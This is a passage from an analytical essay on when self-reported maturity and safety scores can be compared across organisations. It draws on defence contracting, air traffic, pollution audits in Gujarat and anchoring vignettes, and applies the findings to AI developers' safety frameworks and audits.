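Under SB 53, a company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives published promises some force, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, xAI stated that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. In the August version, it says only that it "may" do so, a commitment that is almost impossible to violate. The law had not yet taken effect, so it did not necessarily cause the change. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

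Two companies that both comply with SB 53 may have met very different standards, whereas American defence contractors all have to score themselves on the same 110 requirements. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is also small for companies that spend billions on computing.

The European approach is better suited to comparison, because the AI Office receives frameworks that are supposed to meet the same criteria. But the public benefits less because, as Wan and colleagues point out, the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Penalties under the relevant part of the Act were due to start in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly the EU will enforce it.

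### Grading the audit

None of these rankings shows whether an outsider with access to a company's internal records would agree with its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for this, called AI Assurance Levels, which would grade how much confidence an audit can provide, not how safe the company is. The confidence labels in the Pentagon's database of contractors' scores serve a similar purpose.

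The distinction matters because a thorough audit can find poor safety. Suppose one developer reports excellent safeguards after a brief review of its documents, while another gets a mediocre result from auditors who have tested its models and interviewed its staff. The second developer has the worse result but much better evidence. A customer couldn't tell which developer is safer, because nobody has examined the first closely enough. It would be a mistake to choose the first on its result alone, or to choose the second by treating its higher assurance level as a safety grade.

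The levels would be useful only if auditors had enough access and could report what they found. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for deep access to companies' information and for assurance that continues as risks change. Continuing assurance suits this industry because a new model can make last year's audit obsolete. The paper also examines alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

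Getting the results published may be harder. Stelling and colleagues checked whether twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored 0%. A developer could therefore commission a rigorous audit and withhold an embarrassing result, as the defence contractor MORSECORP did with its consultant's score.

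## What has to hold before scores can be compared across organisations

Customers, regulators and journalists compare AI developers' scores even though nobody can fully check them. People have done the same with scores in other industries. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Who scored | What was at stake | Evidence for the score | Who checked | How self-scores compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
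| Software suppliers (CMM) | A team made up mostly of employees | Contracts | Documents and interviews from a few projects | A lead appraiser, at the company's expense | Unknown |
| Aircraft maker (SPICE) | Pairs of one insider and one outsider | Nothing | The same interviews for both | Each checked the other | About 79% identical; insiders were sometimes more generous and sometimes stricter |
| IT staff at a global company | 80 or so employees | Nothing official | None | Researchers, with three interviews and documents | Up to a level too high |
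| Air traffic providers | The provider | Binding EU targets | A justification for each answer | The national authority | Unknown; interviewers in 2010–11 often had scores changed |
| Drug plants | The plant | Nothing | A discussion by video | The FDA's consultants | At one plant, 0.3 levels lower than the assessors' |
| Defence contractors | The contractor | Contracts, and a fraud suit if the score is false | A written security plan | Government assessors, for some | About 250 to 280 points too high in two fraud cases; otherwise unknown |
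| British departments | The department | Scrutiny and the cost of improvements | Documents for each rating | An accredited reviewer | Too high, by an unpublished amount |
| Factory managers | The manager | Nothing | None | Interviewers, and data on productivity | Almost no relation to productivity |
| Companies using AI risk frameworks | An executive or a team | Customers' trust, or nothing | Often only the answers | Often nobody | Unknown |
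| Frontier AI developers | The developer | The release of a model | Its own tests | Outsiders, mostly from public documents | Unknown |

Self-scores were higher than outsiders' scores in most cases where someone compared the two. States also rated their own readiness for health emergencies higher than outsiders did, although that gap seems to have narrowed. The exceptions cover only nine items at one drug plant and a few processes at the aircraft maker. But people are more likely to check scores they already distrust, so the published comparisons probably make self-assessment look worse than it usually is.

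Removing the incentive to exaggerate does not make self-scores accurate. Factory managers had nothing to gain from high ratings, and their ratings were still useless for telling good firms from bad ones. The largest gaps do come from two defence contractors, which had the most to gain, but those companies are on the list because the government pursued them.

The wording of the questions may matter as much. Neither the drug plant nor the factory managers gained anything from a high score. The plant chose between described levels for specific practices and came close to the assessors' scores, while the managers rated their whole firm from 1 to 10. This fits the idea that people can report what they do but not how good it is. The evidence is weak, though, because it includes only one plant and the assessors had seen its answers.

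Who answers the questionnaire also matters. In *Do CEOs Know Best?*, Bloom, Cheng and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Chinese firms, asking the chief executive, a random sample of senior managers, and workers about management. The three groups' scores were correlated, but far from perfectly. All three were also related to the firm's performance, so each group knew something about how well the firm was run. If a chief executive answers for one supplier and engineers answer for another, some of the difference between the suppliers' scores may come from who answered.

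The cases differ in too many ways for us to tell how much each of these factors contributes. A large buyer could find out by telling a random half of its suppliers that their scores would affect contracts and the other half that only researchers would see them, then auditing firms from both groups. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### Seven conditions

The cases do suggest what has to hold before a difference between two scores is likely to reflect a difference between two organisations.

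1. Both scores have the same scope and come from the same version of the questionnaire and the same scoring rule. Software suppliers broke this condition when they advertised a level for the whole company that appraisers had based on a few projects. The *Annual Monitoring Report 2023* warns against comparing air traffic providers' levels across versions.

2. The levels have concrete descriptions. An air traffic provider's safety culture survey, for example, is easier to verify than its attitude to safety.

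3. Each rating rests on evidence that someone else can examine. British departments had to submit evidence with their ratings, which is how reviewers could discover that some ratings were too high.

4. The raters have had training, and someone has measured how far they agree. At the aircraft maker, only the measurement revealed how much agreement varied between processes.

5. The organisations have similar things at stake. The medical device sites in the FDA's pilot had much less to gain from a high score than defence contractors do.

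6. Someone checks the scores, and a false score has consequences. MORSECORP corrected its score only after a government subpoena.

7. The results for each item are public, or at least available to the people who compare the scores. The British cyber reviews fail this condition for outsiders, because the government keeps both sets of ratings to itself.

Scores can't be compared unless they share the same scope, framework version and scoring rule. If one company scores a single chatbot and another scores all its AI systems, their scores aren't comparable, however honest the companies are or how good their auditors. The other conditions can partly make up for one another. For example, differences in stakes matter less when checks are strict, and concrete descriptions reduce the need for training.

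The World Management Survey illustrates this trade-off between concreteness and coverage. For use in developing countries, the researchers wrote a scoring grid so detailed that it is almost a checklist. Scur and colleagues report that it leaves little room for interpretation, so the interviewers don't have to be highly trained. But because the grid is so specific, it covers only what its designers thought of in advance.

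The same researchers also found that the way answers were averaged made little difference to how strongly scores were related to performance, because firms that did well on one practice tended to do well on the others. This is reassuring for anyone comparing averages, but it does not extend to rules that take the lowest answer as the score, like the one for air traffic providers.

Scores from the same questionnaire may not be comparable if different bodies run it. Statistical offices in several countries have sent manufacturers their own versions of the tick-box management survey. Scur and colleagues consider the scores easy to compare within Britain, but harder to compare between Britain and the United States. The same problem arises when two companies score themselves on different consultancies' versions of the NIST framework.

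### Measuring agreement properly

Many organisations say their assessors are trained, but few publish how often those assessors agree. El Emam and colleagues recommend that ordinary assessment teams split into two groups with similar experience, look at the same evidence and rate it before discussing it, much as the pairs at the aircraft maker did.

The rule against discussion is easy to break by accident. Assessment teams often meet at the end of each day to discuss their findings. If the two groups talk about a supplier's weaknesses on Tuesday, their ratings on Friday are no longer independent, and the groups will appear to agree more than they would have without talking.

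It is best to publish agreement for each practice. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) did this for the SPICE capability scale and found that agreement was generally high but low for one practice, which an overall figure would have hidden. Questionnaire designers can rewrite or drop a single bad question, and a buyer can ignore it.

Raters' standards can also change over time. In the World Management Survey, trainers who have worked on several waves rescore a random set of interviews. If they give old interviews lower scores than the original interviewers did, standards have probably become stricter. The FDA's drug scheme and the British cyber reviews could rescore old case files in the same way, if they keep them.

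Training is harder to ensure when organisations score themselves, because they may not have anyone to train. The National Audit Office reports that in 2023–24 more than half of the cyber security posts in several British departments were vacant. A department like that may rate itself inaccurately because it lacks the staff who would know the answers.

### Rating the same described case

Two firms can do equally good work and still give themselves different scores because one has a stricter idea of what "largely implemented" means. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, found a way to measure such differences. Respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people, who are described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. Since everyone reads the same texts, any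 consistent difference in the vignette ratings must come from how respondents use the scale.

In 2002, the researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, and nothing like that had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexican respondents.

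The respondents also rated five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Moses, can't vote, believes that nobody in the government cares and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves lower than they rated Moses. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the five imaginary people, the order of the two countries reversed.

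The method would work much the same way for maturity scores. Suppose two firms each rate how well they test their AI software for bias, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rate three imaginary companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| | Firm X's rating | Firm Y's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ash tests its software only after a complaint. | 3 | 1 |
| Birch tests every release and follows a written procedure. | 4 | 2 |
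| Cedar does the same and blocks any release that fails. | 5 | 4 |
| The firm itself | 4 | 3 |
| **Where the firm places itself** | **Level with Birch** | **Between Birch and Cedar** |

Firm X has the higher score, but Firm Y places itself higher among the imaginary companies. Y scores more strictly, and it probably tests its software better than X does.

King and colleagues make two assumptions. The first, which they call response consistency, is that people judge themselves by the same standards they apply to the imaginary cases. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the descriptions of those cases in the same way, apart from random error. If a bank imagined Birch's "written procedure" as a 60-page manual and a start-up imagined a one-page checklist, their ratings of Birch would not be comparable.

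Response consistency is the bigger problem when a contract is at stake. A firm that wants to look good can rate Birch and Cedar strictly and itself generously, and the correction would then place it higher. Vignettes also can't reveal a manager's factual mistakes. If Firm Y's manager wrongly believes that staff test every release, the firm's place between Birch and Cedar is wrong too.

In a cheaper version, only a random subset of respondents rates the vignettes. This version estimates how standards vary with known characteristics, such as country or age, and adjusts everyone's answers accordingly. For companies, it could correct for a tendency of banks to rate themselves more strictly than retailers do, but not for a single retailer that rates itself unusually generously.

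Vignettes are probably more useful for comparing assessors than for comparing the organisations they assess, because assessors usually gain less from a particular score and so have less reason to apply a double standard. For instance, all the national authorities that verify air traffic providers' answers could rate the same description of a provider. If one authority rated it level B and the others rated it level C, the Commission would have evidence that a B from that country might be a C elsewhere.

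### Auditing a random sample

Vignettes adjust scores but don't establish the facts. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, mentions the alternative of checking answers against an external standard, such as comparing what people say about whether they voted with public records. For organisations, that standard is an audit. Auditing every organisation is expensive, but a buyer or regulator can audit a random sample and use the results to judge the rest.

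As an invented example, suppose several hundred firms score themselves from 1 to 5. A regulator picks some of them at random, and its auditors rate them on the same questionnaire without seeing their scores. On average, the self-scores are 0.8 levels too high. The excess has a standard deviation of 0.6 across firms, so about two thirds of the firms score themselves between 0.2 and 1.4 levels too high.

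A buyer has to choose between two unaudited firms. Firm P gave itself 3.6 and Firm Q gave itself 3.1. Subtracting the same 0.8 from both gives best estimates of 2.8 and 2.3 for their true scores, so the difference is still 0.5.

The variation between firms does not cancel out. P may have exaggerated by 1.4 levels and Q by only 0.2, in which case Q is better. Each firm's exaggeration is uncertain by 0.6, so the difference between them is uncertain by

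√(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85.

The observed difference of 0.5 is 0.59 times this uncertainty (0.5/0.85). If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 72% chance that P is truly better. A buyer who always chose the higher-scoring firm in such cases would pick the worse one more than a quarter of the time.

| Difference between two self-scores | Probability that the higher scorer is truly better |
|---|---|
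| 0.2 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1.0 | 88% |
| 1.4 | 95% |

A buyer who wants to be 95% sure would need a difference of 1.4 levels, which is over a third of the whole scale.

The constant part of the bias does matter if the buyer sets a minimum. Suppose the buyer requires a true score of at least 2.5. Both firms appear to meet it, judging by their own scores. After the correction, P has about a 69% chance of meeting it and Q about 37%.

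Auditing more of the other firms would not help much with the choice between P and Q. With 36 audits, the regulator would know the average exaggeration to within about 0.1 (0.6/√36, the standard error). With 3,600 it would know the average almost exactly, but firms would still typically differ from that average by 0.6. Learning more about P and Q requires auditing them, or improving the questionnaire so that firms differ less in how they answer it.

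The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The regulator chose the audited firms at random, and P and Q are from the same population. The fraud cases against MORSECORP and LOGZONE could not replace such a sample.
- One firm's exaggeration is independent of the other's. If the same consultant filled in both questionnaires, the errors might be similar and largely cancel out.
- Exaggeration does not depend on how good a firm is. Officials in two of the cases believed that weaker organisations overrated themselves more.
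- The buyer knew nothing about the firms beforehand. If firms' true scores are known to lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.6, then a high self-score is more likely to be an exaggeration and the 72% falls to about 66%.
- The audits are correct.

The last assumption can fail in two ways. If auditors make random errors, some of the 0.6 comes from the audits. With an audit error of 0.3, the firms' own variation would be only 0.52 (√(0.6² − 0.3²)), and the probability that P is better would rise to about 75%. This is a small change, and the regulator can estimate the error by sending two auditors to some of the firms. Lenient auditors are a much worse problem. If they overrate every firm by 0.6, the regulator will find an average exaggeration of only 0.2 and conclude that self-assessment works well.

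### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that auditors can be that lenient when the audited company chooses and pays them. Since 1996, polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

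Under the old system, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

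The researchers randomly put about half of the factories into a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

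Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories in the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
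| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old one, 73% of auditors' readings for soot and other airborne particles were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because random mistakes would not have clustered just below the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. This rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. It also means that an auditor's qualifications are not enough to show that a report is reliable, because the auditors had the same qualifications under both systems.

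The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so honest reports now exposed the worst polluters to those penalties. Accurate measurement can evidently improve performance if someone acts on the results.

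The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped at the factories in the new system just when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, so this evidence is weaker. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A fixed fee, for instance, would do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor.

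Maturity audits rely more on judgement than pollution audits do. Two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a practice is "largely" or "partially" in place, while engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. A second visit would therefore catch fewer false ratings in a maturity audit, because the first auditor could always defend a generous rating as a matter of judgement. A bonus for matching the second assessor's rating might also teach auditors to guess it. Concrete descriptions of each maturity level would reduce both problems.

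The size of the effect in Gujarat may therefore not carry over to maturity scores, but the incentive does. CMM appraisers, the Pentagon's third-party assessors and the bodies that certify AI management systems are all paid by the companies they judge. A buyer who uses their results to test self-scores should have a few of the audits repeated by assessors whom the audited companies neither choose nor pay.

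### Applying the conditions to AI scores

Scores based on the NIST framework usually fail the condition that scope, version and scoring rule must match, because NIST leaves the scope and the scoring to each company. A buyer can fix much of this at almost no cost by telling every bidder to score the system it is offering against the same list of practices, using the same formula. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry comes closer to meeting the condition, since companies answer questions about an AI service based on the same set of controls, but a customer should still check that two suppliers used the same version. Frontier developers' safety frameworks are furthest from meeting it, because no formula can convert one company's thresholds into another's.

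Few AI frameworks describe their levels concretely, which is why the hiring software in the earlier example could get either a 2 or a 4. A grid like the World Management Survey's could prevent much of this inconsistency, for example by requiring tests covering sex, ethnicity, age and disability at the top level. But the grid would need frequent updates, and each one would make older scores less comparable with new ones. A precise list of tests written for a chatbot, for instance, may miss the risks of an agent that can send e-mails and spend money.

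The evidence behind AI scores is often a company's own description of its work. The assessors in Huang and colleagues' test often disagreed about how much a written policy should count without proof that anyone follows it. A framework could settle this in advance, for example by accepting a policy as evidence for the lowest level only and requiring test results or logs for anything higher. This would also make exaggeration harder, because a year of logs is harder to produce than a written policy.

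Little research has examined agreement between AI assessors, but that test offers a starting point. Other assessors could rate the same frozen project files and compare their results, as with a vignette but using real evidence. Organisers would need new cases from time to time, because assessors could look up the published ratings of the old ones.

Even among frontier developers, the incentive to exaggerate depends on how capable the model is. A developer whose model is far below a dangerous threshold loses nothing by reporting this truthfully, but one whose model may just have crossed it faces delays and expensive safeguards if it says so. Self-assessments are therefore probably least reliable for models that may have crossed a dangerous threshold, which are the ones that matter most.

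Checks on AI scores are rare and mostly weak. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat's old system. California can fine a frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for setting a threshold too high.

Some AI schemes already meet the publication condition. Companies' questionnaires are public at the registry's first level, and SaferAI published its reasoning for every score it gave to safety frameworks. The registry also shows that a company has passed an outside audit, but customers don't see which of the company's answers the auditor would have changed.

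The registry would be a good place to try random audits. The Alliance could pick several dozen self-assessments each year, assign and pay the auditors itself, and publish how many answers they raised, lowered and left unchanged. Customers would know roughly how far to trust the unaudited self-assessments. The Alliance could recover the cost through a small fee from every company in the registry, so that auditors wouldn't depend on any one company for their pay.

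That approach doesn't suit frontier developers, because there are only about a dozen of them. Four audits would give a poor estimate of the average exaggeration, and the average wouldn't be much use for judging the other eight companies anyway. It would make more sense to audit every company but check only some of its claims. Suppose a developer makes 100 claims about its safety practices and 10 are false. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim. But some claims matter far more than others, so the auditor should check every claim about the most dangerous capabilities and sample only from the rest.
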